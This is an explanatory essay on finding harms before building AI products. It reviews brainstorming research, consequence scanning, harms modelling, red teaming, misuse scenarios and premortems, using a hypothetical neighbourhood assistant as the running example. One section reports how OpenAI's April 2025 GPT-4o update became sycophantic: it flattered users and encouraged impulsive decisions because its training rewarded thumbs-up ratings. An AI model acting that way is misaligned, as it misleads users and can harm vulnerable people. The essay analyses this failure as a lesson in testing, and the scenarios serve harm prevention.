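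Hindsight bias strongly affects how people assign blame. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group of people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about a quarter said yes. A second group was told that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and more than half judged the city negligent. Warning people about the bias made little difference.

A list of possible harms can also make a harm seem more foreseeable in hindsight than it was. Suppose the neighbourhood team lists 40 possible harms, including burglary, and a year later a burglar uses the assistant to find an empty house. That item will look like a warning the team ignored, because people will forget the other 39, most of which never happened. To judge the team fairly, we would need to know how likely and how serious each harm seemed at the time.

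Hindsight bias is not always an excuse, though, because documents from before the event can show what people knew and sometimes that somebody gave a clear warning. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from chatbots that keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". That remark, made in 2025, could be hindsight on its own, but Krueger had tested OpenAI's technology in 2020 with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing advice. Employees also argued in memos and messages at the time about emotional dependence on chatbots.

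### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it every few months. The 25 April update made it markedly sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It praised poor ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

Training caused the flattery. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

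Everyone involved already knew about sycophancy. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, and Anthropic, a rival company, had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had discouraged it in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and says it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". But none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and it had not yet made its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, part of the launch process.

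The tests that OpenAI did run mostly looked good. In the A/B test, users preferred the new version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But after the company's own "vibe check", some of its experienced testers said the model felt slightly off.

The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's manner set up a Slack channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company had more than a vague sense that something was wrong.

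OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". It finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began returning users to an earlier version. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same name, the programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

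That is probably right, but it is easier to say in hindsight. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. A company that cancelled every launch somebody felt uneasy about would release very little. The missing test is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had already named the behaviour as one to avoid and a competitor had been measuring it for three years.

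The quick withdrawal partly supports learning by release, but OpenAI went back only to its March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. That version was better at maths, science and coding than the one before it, and the company didn't want to lose those gains. OpenAI therefore faced Collingridge's problem within about a month, because it already had reasons to keep the version it had released.

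Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Not all of the cases came from the April update, which lasted only a few days, and a news investigation can't establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused. Still, the cases suggest that the problem was much larger than that one update.

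#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even small updates.

It also started measuring sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with its next main model in August, describes a sycophancy score that the company used to test and train the model. GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a fixed set of conversations and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers. These figures are OpenAI's own, but a comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists also found GPT-5 better at recognising mental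 health problems. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI added new sets of tests in October 2025, including one for emotional reliance.

OpenAI was still under pressure to keep users engaged. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by year's end. In June 2026 a group of 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records could show how the company weighed reducing sycophancy against retaining users.

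### Naming, measuring and giving weight

Someone names a hazard by raising it in a meeting or writing it down. The team needs a test to measure how common or serious it is. The hazard affects the decision only if a bad result can change or stop the launch.

OpenAI's own account shows that a company can know about a hazard without having a test for it that can stop a launch. Before April 2025, the company had named sycophancy but had no launch test for it. It tested for hallucination, where a model states something false as though it were true, but used the results more to track progress than to block a launch. Its tests for direct harm by malicious users could stop a release.

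xAI's assessment of Grok went wrong at a different point, with its "low" rating. A number or label in a document can look like a measurement when it is only somebody's guess.

A test might not have stopped the GPT-4o update either. The company kept the March version even after its chief executive had publicly called it too sycophantic. Keeping it may have been reasonable, depending on how much flattery the company would accept in exchange for better maths.

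At the idea stage, a team can name hazards and plan how to test for them, but it has nothing to measure yet. For the neighbourhood assistant, someone could write 50 questions that a burglar or a jealous former partner might ask, to try on the first prototype. Before seeing any encouraging usage figures, the team could also agree how many revealing answers would be too many.

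## Structured brainstorming about harm

Experiments on brainstorming suggest that when a team lists possible harms in an open discussion, much of what its members know goes unused. Several published methods organise the conversation differently, and most need only an hour or two and some sticky notes.

### Why open discussion finds less

Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, gave groups four rules: produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on other people's, and don't criticise. He claimed that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. In 1958 Taylor, Berry and Block tested this by having people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. Four people working alone produced nearly twice as many ideas between them as a real group did, even with duplicates counted only once.

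*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared brainstorming in groups with working alone. People working alone produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, which all used groups of only two people, found no difference. The results on quality are less clear. People working alone scored higher on total quality, but mostly because they had more ideas, and there was no consistent pattern for measures such as the number of good ideas.

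Group members might produce fewer ideas than people working alone because they coast on others' work, fear being judged, or have to wait their turn to speak. Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to separate these explanations. In the first, 48 schoolboys spent 15 minutes suggesting how to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Boys who expected an individual assessment produced more ideas, but groups still produced fewer than individuals, so coasting could not be the whole explanation. Fear of judgement reduced the output of people working alone, but it did not clearly explain the gap between groups and individuals. Having to take turns speaking accounted for most of the groups' lost output.

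Someone waiting to speak may forget an idea or decide that it no longer fits, and listening to others interrupts their own thinking. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed in *Production blocking and idea generation* that the delay between having an idea and saying it interferes with having the next one. Lack of speaking time is probably not the problem, since groups usually run out of ideas well before the session ends.

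Fear of judgement may matter more in a company than it did in these experiments, because a junior designer whose manager has just proposed the neighbourhood assistant has more to lose than a student among strangers. In a 1969 study by Collaros and Anderson, people who were told that everyone else in their group had been in brainstorming groups before offered the fewest ideas and felt the most inhibited. They may also have thought that the others didn't need their help.

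Groups also settle on a theme too early. *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*, a research review (Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy, 2018), describes an unspoken pressure to agree, which can leave a group with a narrow range of superficial ideas. If the first person to speak about the assistant mentions burglars, the group may spend the next ten minutes on crime and never discuss the plumber.

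The review recommends dividing a problem into parts, because people think of the obvious answers first and need a reason to keep looking. It also recommends writing ideas down and passing them around. In the reviewers' own short workshop, this produced twice as many ideas as talking. Talking face to face seems to work better for evaluating the ideas afterwards.

These experiments counted ideas, mostly on everyday topics, and did not test whether predictions were correct. A longer list of harms could therefore contain more unlikely ones. Still, a team can cross out a silly entry in seconds but can't discuss a harm that nobody wrote down.

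### Consequence Scanning

The British think tank Doteveryone released Consequence Scanning in 2019 for teams that build software in short cycles. According to its *Consequence Scanning* page, participants answer three questions: What are the intended and unintended consequences of this product or feature? Which positive consequences do we want to focus on? Which consequences do we want to mitigate?

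The first question keeps "intended" separate from "good". An intended consequence can be harmful, and an unintended one can be welcome.

Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Recommended Structure* sets out the session in two phases, ideation and action. The first four steps below belong to ideation.

1. The facilitator explains the focus of the session and puts up the intended consequences.
2. Everyone answers the first question quietly, drawing on their own expertise and experience.
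3. Participants post their notes and group similar ones together.
4. In a second quiet period, they add consequences that other people's notes have brought to mind.
5. They sort the notes into three categories: act, influence and monitor.
6. The facilitator asks the second and third questions, and everyone votes at once by putting dots on notes.
7. The group discusses what the consequences it can act on mean for the product, looks for quick improvements and assigns responsibilities.

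Nobody has to wait for a turn during the quiet periods, and people can still build on each other's ideas in the second one. Voting all at once makes it harder to copy the boss. The brainstorming research supports these choices, although it tested writing and turn-taking in general, not this procedure.

Digital Catapult's *Avoiding unintended consequences through an agile approach* (2019), which introduced the method, recommends inviting more people than usually attend a product team's meetings. They include researchers and designers, who represent users, and people from security, risk, marketing, customer service and policy. For the neighbourhood assistant, the most useful participant might be a moderator who has read years of residents' complaints about one another.

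Participants sort the consequences into three groups. "Act" covers consequences they can deal with themselves. "Influence" covers those that depend on somebody they can persuade. Salesforce's training page *Plan a Consequence Scanning Workshop* gives the example of taking a concern to senior management. "Monitor" covers matters outside the team's control that it should still watch, such as the political climate.

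**The output** is a log of the answers, with a person responsible for each action. The team copies the actions into its backlog, its list of pending work. Salesforce recommends a separate meeting to set priorities. It also asks participants to bring a list of intended consequences to the brainstorming session, so that they can spend the session on the rest.

#### When to hold a session

Doteveryone recommends holding a session when a team first conceives a product, again when it plans its schedule, and again when it creates features. Two organisations that tried the method found that the first session can come too early.

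The team behind GOV.UK Forms, a service for making British government forms, held a one-hour workshop as it prepared to open the service to many more users. *Consequence scanning* (2023), a post on the government's design blog, describes the session. Two facilitators sent out questions beforehand, including who might not benefit and who would be accountable if something went wrong. Colleagues who couldn't attend added notes to a shared online board. Afterward, the team sorted the themes into now, next and later, and wrote tickets for the actions. The team concluded that the method works best on a narrow question about a well-defined idea and is "not that useful" for new, undefined ones. It also found that an hour left little time for discussion.

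mySociety, a British charity that makes tools for reporting local problems, reached a similar view. In mySociety's *What is consequence scanning?*, it explains that it took up the method when it was extending its street-fault reporting service to noise and antisocial behaviour, where residents report people instead of potholes. When a session came too early, the consequences were very general, or people brought their own assumptions and focused on the wrong things.

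A team can also wait too long, because people criticise an idea less freely once they have put work into it. For the neighbourhood assistant, the best time is probably just after somebody writes the concept page and before anyone builds a prototype. A description like "Answers questions about local streets and people" gives the group something specific to object to, whereas "Help newcomers find answers" would produce notes about people relying too much on technology.

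### A session on the neighbourhood assistant

Suppose the company invites eight employees, including a moderator, a privacy lawyer and someone from customer service. The facilitator reads out the concept page and uses some of mySociety's prompts about unintended users, weak security, changes in social norms and what people will stop doing. An hour later, the log might contain these entries.

| Consequence | Intended? | Who gains or loses | Category | Next step |
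|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer quickly learns which road floods and how to get a parking permit | Yes | Users gain | Act | Test with people who moved in recently |
| The company can see which questions the board never answers | No | All residents could gain | Act | Product manager publishes a monthly list without names |
| Someone asks about a house and learns that an ambulance came twice last month | No | The household loses, with or without an account | Act | Engineer blocks questions about private addresses |
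| The assistant combines several posts to give a teenager's name, school and Saturday mowing route | No | The teenager loses | Act | Lawyer drafts a rule excluding posts about children |
| A summary wrongly reports that the corner shop has failed a hygiene inspection | No | The shopkeeper loses | Act | Customer service designs a correction form that needs no account |
| The model provider keeps copies of posts that residents have deleted | No | The authors and the people they wrote about lose | Influence | Lawyer asks for a deletion clause in the contract |
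| Residents write less about one another because the assistant may repeat it | No | Some lose useful news, others gain privacy | Monitor | Analyst tracks the number of posts each month |

The entry about the teenager is probably the easiest for an open discussion to miss. No single post gives all three facts, so a moderator checking posts one by one would find nothing wrong. To spot the harm, someone has to know that the assistant will search the whole board, and someone else has to remember what people write about teenagers.

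The last entry is neither clearly good nor clearly bad, which also happened with some of the outcomes at the GOV.UK Forms workshop.

Sorting harms by how much control the team has can lead it to neglect serious ones. The provider's copies might matter more than anything in the "act" category, but the team can only ask for a contract clause, and people tend to work on what they can finish. Voting can also skew priorities. If eight employees get three dots each, the result reflects only their worries, and they may favour harms that would embarrass the company or that are easy to fix. Somebody with authority still has to choose which harms to prevent and which to accept. The method's three questions are also framed as if the product will be built, so someone who thinks it shouldn't be has no obvious place to put the note.

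### Methods that look elsewhere

#### The Futures Wheel

A Futures Wheel is a diagram for tracing the indirect consequences of a change. Jerome Glenn, a futures researcher, devised it in the early 1970s. A group writes the change in the middle of a large sheet, puts its direct consequences in a ring around it, and asks what each of those would lead to. The answers form a second ring, and the group can add a third.

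Policy Horizons Canada (2018), a foresight unit in the Canadian government, published a timetable for a similar exercise that it calls a cascade diagram. The group spends 15 minutes agreeing on what the change is, 10 on first-order consequences, and 30 on second-, third- and fourth-order consequences. It then discusses the most important and surprising results for 10 minutes. With introductions and a review, the exercise takes 85 minutes. *The Future Ripples Method* (Epp et al., 2022) adapts the wheel for teams that find a full foresight process too burdensome, and describes four workshops used to refine this version.

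For the neighbourhood assistant, the group might write "residents ask the assistant to recommend a plumber" in the middle. As a direct consequence, the plumbers whom neighbours praise most get more work. In the second ring, other plumbers notice this and ask friends to post compliments. In the third, the board fills with false praise, and plumbers who refuse to cheat lose customers. A group using Consequence Scanning could produce the same entry, but its procedure does not include the second and third steps.

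The outer rings are also the most speculative. If each step has an even chance of following from the one before, a third-order consequence has a one-in-eight chance. People may feel much surer than that, because a detailed chain of events sounds convincing. The company shouldn't redesign the assistant around one such chain, but it could easily watch for a sudden rise in praise for plumbers.

#### Empathy Mapping

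An empathy map focuses on one person. A common version is a sheet divided into what that person says, thinks, does and feels. The designer Dave Gray developed the method at the consultancy XPLANE. Companies usually map a customer, but a team looking for external consequences can map someone who will never use the product.

The woman at number 14 has no account on the board. Before going on holiday, she asks her neighbour to take in her bins. He will be away that Tuesday, so he posts a request for help. She might feel watched if she found out that the assistant could repeat his post. The map shows that a privacy setting for account holders wouldn't protect her, because she didn't write the post and has no settings to change.

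A list of consequences can easily miss a detail like this because it doesn't follow anyone through their week. But the map covers only one person at a time, and the team invented her. If nobody on the team has ever had reason to hide an address, the map may not include that fear.

#### Harms modelling

Microsoft's harms modelling uses a prepared table of harms. The table's main headings are injury, denial of important services, infringement of human rights, and damage to democratic and social structures. The team describes the product and the people it could affect, then goes through the table and judges how severe each possible harm would be, how many people it would affect, how likely it is, and how often it would happen.

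The table helps a team find harms outside its members' own experience. Someone considering denial of services might realise that an insurer could use the neighbourhood assistant to look for reasons to reject a claim. A team using empathy maps would find this only if it had already thought to draw one for a claimant. A team should be more cautious about the ratings, because any rating made before the feature exists is a guess, as xAI's "low" rating for Grok was.

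#### Judgment Call

Judgment Call is a Microsoft card game that Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy described in a 2019 conference paper. The group lists the people a product affects. Each player then draws cards that assign them one of those people, an ethical principle such as privacy or fairness, and a star rating. The player writes a review of the product as that person, with that rating, and reads it aloud for discussion.

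One player's cards might call for a two-star review about privacy, written as the teenager's mother. Another player might get five stars, also for privacy, and have to explain why a resident would trust the assistant. Players therefore have to argue for benefits and harms they might not have thought of. The cards may also reduce fear of judgement, because a junior employee can criticise the manager's idea in character. Writing a one-star review is somewhat like a premortem, in which a team assumes that its project has failed and explains why.

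The reviews are fiction, and a funny or moving one can get more attention than the harm it describes deserves. The game suits a team that finds it hard to say anything critical. Harms modelling would be more useful to a team that already has a long list of harms.

### Two studies of newer tools

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues developed the AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit for designers who are still choosing an idea. It has 24 cards, each with a value such as autonomy or trustworthiness, some questions and an example. Fourteen cover values a design should promote, and ten cover values it should protect. The toolkit also has a library of eight things AI can do, such as detecting or forecasting, and a grid with one value on each axis, where designers place their concepts to see how the values conflict.

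In the first part of the study, 30 designers with AI experience watched videos about the toolkit's cards and library. They rated the toolkit 6.47 out of 7 for usefulness but only 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. Having to leave their usual software for a separate website put off 26 of them. Twenty-one complained about the sliders for scoring each value, and one asked what the difference was between a 5 and a 6 on trust. The researchers removed the sliders and moved the toolkit to FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use.

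Next, 12 designers each spent about 45 minutes on a concept using the revised toolkit. Half of them had to design something that would help city residents feel connected to their neighbours. One planned a personalised neighbourhood feed for every resident. The grid made this designer wonder whether people who each see a different neighbourhood are really living together, so the designer added a shared feed to the next version.

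Designers who saw the harm cards in the first ten minutes changed the core of their concept 3.26 times on average, against 1.84 times for the others. This is weak evidence for thinking about harm early. The researchers don't report randomly assigning who saw the cards early, so the more reflective designers may have reached for them sooner. The averages are also odd, since whole-number counts from 12 or fewer people can't produce either figure. No comparison group worked without the toolkit, and a concept that has changed three times isn't necessarily safer. All the participants were designers, who may enjoy this kind of reflection more than engineers on a deadline.

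*AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did include a comparison. AI LEGO is a web tool that divides the plan for an AI system into stages, from defining the problem to collecting feedback. A developer describes each stage in a block, and colleagues without technical training review the blocks with a checklist. In the full version, they can also ask a language model to play people the system might affect.

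The researchers recruited 18 practitioners and formed six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. The teams worked on scenarios adapted from real AI incidents, with the names removed. Each developer wrote three plans, one in an ordinary Google document and two with AI LEGO. The manager and the designer then reviewed the plans separately, for about 15 minutes each. They had Microsoft's harms modelling table for the Google document, the checklist for one AI LEGO plan, and both the checklist and the simulated people for the other.

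Reviewers found an average of 1.9 problems when using the document and the Microsoft table, 3.7 when using the checklist, and 5.6 when using the checklist and simulated people. Two of the researchers rated the problems without knowing which tool the reviewers had used. They rated the problems found with AI LEGO as more likely to happen, with a median of 3 or more on a four-point scale, compared with 2 for those found with the ordinary document. They found no significant difference in severity.

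The large difference in numbers doesn't show that harms modelling is a poor method, because the study tested a clearer plan and a different review method together. The developers' plans were easier to follow in AI LEGO, and several reviewers complained of jargon and inconsistent structure in the documents. Only 12 people reviewed plans, and none of them knew their teammates. They also never met to discuss what they had found, so in that respect AI LEGO resembles only the quiet part of Consequence Scanning.

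Several reviewers said the simulated people widened their view, for example to include effects on jobs. One worried that they couldn't tell which harms were true or important without separate research. Wu and colleagues call the simulations a starting point and no substitute for talking to real people. Workshops reported in 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, have since compared methods for finding harms with and without AI.

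### Staff or the people affected

In most of these methods, employees speak for people who aren't there. This is practical because employees can see confidential plans, know what the team could change, and can meet again next week. They may also have relevant experience of their own, since a company with a few hundred staff will employ tenants, carers and people who have had trouble with a neighbour.

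But employees tend to imagine other people's lives from the outside. In Doteveryone's list of participants, researchers and designers represent users, and nobody clearly represents non-users. mySociety recommends inviting users themselves, as well as the officers who run the service. For a noise-reporting service, this could still leave out the people who are reported, such as a young parent with a crying baby or someone whose ex-partner keeps filing complaints.

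#### ECHO

*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) tries a more systematic way to collect the views of people who aren't AI experts. It starts from five kinds of bias that can make an AI system treat some people worse than others, such as training data that leaves some people out, or using a system for something it wasn't designed to do. For each area of use, such as hiring, a language model suggests stakeholders and drafts a short scenario for each combination of stakeholder and bias. Participants read a scenario and choose up to two harms from a list based on the classification by Shelby and colleagues.

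The researchers tried this on medical diagnosis and hiring. Each area had four roles: an individual patient or job applicant, a marginalised group of patients or applicants, the developer, and the hospital or company. Pairing each role with each of five biases made 40 scenarios. After an hour's lecture on bias and harm, 251 students at two European universities judged two scenarios each, and ChatGPT-4 judged all 40. The researchers put the results in a grid with a row for each role and a column for each bias. Each box showed the harms that at least half of the judges had chosen, or the most popular harms if none reached half.

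The answers depended on the area and the role. For patients, damage to health and well-being was the most common choice under every bias, with 47% to 80% of judges choosing it. For job applicants, the most common choice was usually a lost opportunity. For marginalised groups of patients, stereotyping was the most common choice under four of the five biases.

The finer patterns are much less certain. The researchers tested whether different biases led people to choose different harms, once for each of the eight combinations of area and role. One test, for marginalised patients, gave a clear result (p = 0.001). Four others counted as significant only because the researchers set an unusually lenient threshold of 0.10, and the researchers describe results near that threshold as tentative. Each scenario had only about 16 answers. The test also requires independent choices, but one person could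 make two choices about the same scenario.

One result suggests that some students didn't take on the role they were given. When asked what harm a healthcare institution would suffer, students most often chose damage to health and well-being. The researchers interpret this as damage to the institution's reputation, but the students may have been thinking of the patients.

ECHO gathered views from outside a product team, but mostly from young computer science students, who still had to imagine being a patient or a rejected applicant. Participants chose harms from a fixed list, which makes answers easy to count but leaves no room for a new kind of harm. The researchers had removed harms to society from the list because they are hard to trace to one technical choice, so the exercise couldn't have identified a harm such as neighbours no longer answering one another.

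The grid could still be useful if the right people filled it in. The neighbourhood company could write one scenario about a wrong summary and another about a revealing answer, and show both to shopkeepers, tenants and parents of teenagers. It should let them describe the harm in their own words before showing them any list.

#### What participation costs and adds

Paying participants is a small part of the cost. Wu and colleagues gave each practitioner a $35 gift card for about an hour. At that rate, paying six local people would cost the neighbourhood company $210, probably less than it pays its eight employees for an hour. The larger cost is a researcher's time, perhaps a week or two, to find suitable people, explain the idea to them and keep what they say private. The company also has to tell outsiders about a product it hasn't announced.

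Six people are too few to represent a town. If a quarter of residents have a worry, a random group of six has an 82% chance of including at least one of them. If one resident in twenty has it, the chance falls to 26%. The rarer worries may be the most serious, so the company should choose people whose circumstances expose them to harm, even though this makes the group less representative. Their answers can show what kinds of harm are possible, but not how common they are.

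Some people won't come, however carefully the company chooses whom to invite. The woman who runs the corner shop can't leave it at two in the afternoon. Someone hiding from a violent former partner has good reason not to attend a meeting about a local message board, and the company could endanger them by trying to find them. A worker from a domestic abuse charity knows more about such cases than the staff do and could discuss them without exposing anyone.

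For a low-cost feature that handles no information about people, staff can probably brainstorm about harms on their own. The neighbourhood assistant is different because it would answer questions about people who never joined the board. Even two or three conversations with non-users could change the concept by showing that some of them don't know their neighbours write about them. In the interviews by Hagtvedt and colleagues, the encounters that changed AI developers' minds were often of this kind. But if the company has already decided to launch, inviting people to describe their fears wastes their time and gives the launch undeserved respectability.

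### Whether sessions change products

Few studies have followed a harm session through to a released product. About three months after consequence scanning came out, the think tank Doteveryone wrote in *Consequence Scanning Making Waves* that everyone who practised the method was taking "immediate and practical steps". Its evidence was a quotation from the head of a finance start-up and an anonymous survey response. Both people found the method useful, but neither named a feature that had changed. The GOV.UK Forms team wrote tickets, but its post doesn't report which ones it completed. In the studies of AI LEGO and the envisioning toolkit, participants did exercises using ideas that nobody was going to build.

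One reason for the gap, according to Paulus and colleagues, is that few companies will let researchers interrupt their work to test how a group method affects what they produce. The effect of a session is also hard to prove. If the neighbourhood team deletes the line on answering questions about people, the released assistant will show no sign that the line ever existed. Even with both versions of the concept page, nobody could be sure that the session caused the change, because the privacy lawyer might have objected a month later anyway.

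A convincing study would need many proposed features, perhaps 40 or more, and would give a randomly chosen half of them a brainstorming session before the concept was settled. People who didn't know which features had had a session could then compare the released versions, and interviewers could ask non-users about harm six months later. With much less effort, a single company could keep every version of the concept page and record who asked for each change and why. It could then at least check whether the rule about private addresses came out of the session and was still there at launch.

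## Misuse scenarios and imagined failures

A misuse scenario is a short account of how someone could use a feature to do harm, written before a team builds anything. It includes who the person is and what they want. One entry in the neighbourhood team's log lacks those details. In it, someone asks about a house and learns that an ambulance came twice last month. Without knowing who is asking or what they want, nobody can tell whether blocking questions about addresses would stop them. A premortem starts from an imagined failure instead.

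### Thinking like an attacker before there is a model

People who red-team a finished AI system type prompts into it and record which replies are harmful. They learn facts about that system, such as how often its filter lets a private address through.

A team at the idea stage has no replies to read, but it can still work out who would want what the feature offers, which data the feature would access, and what those people could do with a correct answer. The last of these is easy to overlook because red-teamers mostly look for outputs that the makers didn't want. An output that the makers did want can also be dangerous, such as an accurate description of who lives on Mill Lane.

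Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teaming began as this kind of critical thinking and has shrunk to a hunt for flaws in models. The name comes from war games, such as the Prussian army's in the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The paper proposes that when someone first suggests an AI system, the red team should ask whether the problem needs AI at all, what related problems the system might create, and how adversaries might exploit it. Everyone involved should also write down what the system must never do. The neighbourhood team might write that the assistant must never help anyone find out where a particular person lives. The proposal is based on experience, and the paper doesn't test it.

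*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team decides what to attack before it tests a running product. The team starts from the real-world damage that could follow and works back to the ways someone could cause it, because starting from attack techniques tends to produce less useful findings. To imagine the damage, it asks what the system can do and where people will use it, since the same model poses far more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing. A product team can answer both questions from a concept page.

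### The parts of a scenario

Bullwinkel and colleagues break an attack down into the system, the actor, the actor's methods, the weakness that lets them work, and the impact. The details of methods and weaknesses mostly have to wait for a running system. At the idea stage, a useful scenario has six parts:

- the actor, including their access and skill
- the motive, which affects how hard they will try
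- the means, or what exactly the feature supplies
- the person harmed
- the baseline, or what the actor could already do without the feature
- the design choice that would change the outcome

The baseline needs the most care, because a feature can add harm just by saving effort. People often end the discussion by arguing that the posts are already on the board, so the assistant adds nothing. Suppose 20 people a year would search the board by hand for someone who is avoiding them, and half would succeed. If asking a chatbot is so easy that 200 people try, the number of people found doubles even if only one attempt in ten succeeds. Before Grok's image editing, people could already make fake nudes with photo-editing software, but it took time and skill.

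### Two scenarios for the neighbourhood assistant

#### A hostile user

A woman moves to a new town to get away from her former husband. She doesn't join the message board. He guesses which town she has chosen, opens an account and tries to find her street. Nobody has posted her full name, but several neighbours have mentioned her in passing. The assistant connects these mentions and gives him an area small enough to search on foot.

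He could have done this by reading the board for several evenings, but the assistant saves him that time and may make connections he would have missed. If the assistant refused only questions about addresses, he is motivated enough that he would ask about something else. Requiring proof of residence would keep him out but wouldn't stop a hostile neighbour.

The outcome changes if the concept itself limits the assistant to questions about streets, events and services, and keeps posts about private individuals from ever reaching the model. Residents could still find out who runs the allotment waiting list from a short directory of people who have agreed to be named for a public role.

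#### A well-meaning user

A resident notices an unfamiliar man walking slowly down her street at eleven at night. She asks the assistant whether anyone has reported something similar. It finds a theft from March, a complaint about someone looking into parked cars, and a vague description of a third person, and summarises them as if they concerned one man. She warns the whole street. The man she saw is a carer who was walking to a night shift at number 31, and two neighbours stop him the following evening.

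She could already have asked the board, as residents do, but there the family at number 31 could have replied that they knew him. The assistant answers her privately, so they have no chance to correct it. The team could have the assistant show the original posts separately, with their dates, and never merge descriptions of people. The assistant could also pass questions like hers to the board.

"Misuse" is a slightly awkward word for what the resident did, since she wasn't especially careless and asking about local events is what the assistant is for. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) separates malicious use from improper use, such as that of a lawyer who copies a chatbot's output without checking it. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025) has a category of unintentional misuse, in which nobody means any harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues also allow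 for actors with no bad intentions, and a product team should too.

### Abuse cases and threat modelling

The idea of a misuse scenario comes from software security. Engineers had long described what a program should do through use cases, short accounts of a person using it to achieve something. In 1999 John McDermott and Chris Fox proposed also writing abuse cases, in which the interaction harms the system or someone with a stake in it. Abuse cases described the actor's resources, skills and objectives, much as a misuse scenario does. Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl then drew "misuse cases" on the same diagram as the ordinary use cases. Lines showed which functions each misuse case threatened and which new functions would reduce the threat, an early form of the link between a scenario and a design choice.

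Threat modelling covers a whole system more methodically. The team draws the parts of the system and the data that flow between them, checks the drawing against a list of threats, and decides which threats to deal with first. The best-known list, Microsoft's STRIDE, covers spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). A rough sketch of the neighbourhood assistant, with boxes for the posts, the retrieval software, the rented model and the resident, is enough to start. It would show, for example, that residents' posts leave the company every time somebody asks a question.

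STRIDE would probably miss both of the scenarios above. It is designed to find breaches, and neither the former husband nor the worried resident breaks into anything. Both have accounts and are allowed to read every post, and the system works as intended. The people they hurt don't appear on the data-flow diagram because the system exchanges no data with them.

Newer lists for generative AI seem to have a similar gap. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found eight suitable threat-modelling methods for AI in the research literature. They applied three to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports, and compared the results with a standard list of ten security risks for language models. Each method found different threats, and the methods gave little help with risks from outside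 suppliers or with "human-centered" security issues. The study tested only one system, and the seven developers who rated the methods had read a report of the results but had not applied the methods themselves.

### The premortem

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, devised the premortem for plans of any kind. *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout for weather service staff based on his book *The Power of Intuition* (2003), gives the steps.

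1. Everyone gets to know the plan beforehand.
2. The team meets for about an hour, and each person has paper.
3. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has failed completely and embarrassingly. The ball doesn't show why.
4. Everyone spends three minutes writing down reasons for the failure.
5. Each person reads out one reason, and a facilitator writes it on a board. They keep going round until the lists run out.
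6. The group deals with the two or three most worrying reasons and arranges another meeting about the rest.
7. The team looks at the list again every three or four months.

Because participants write quietly, nobody has to wait to speak. The announcement in step 3 also lets people criticize the plan without seeming rude. In a blog post, Patty McDermott (2023) recalls a class in which Klein let participants read the agenda and then asked for comments. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events, but nobody said anything. In a premortem, people can point out such oddities without having to predict failure, because the leader has already announced that the plan failed.

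In one of Klein's examples, which Collins recounts in the online chapter *The premortem*, a team was developing software for planners of air campaigns. A member who had been silent until then wrote that the software wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops people used in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention, and they used it.

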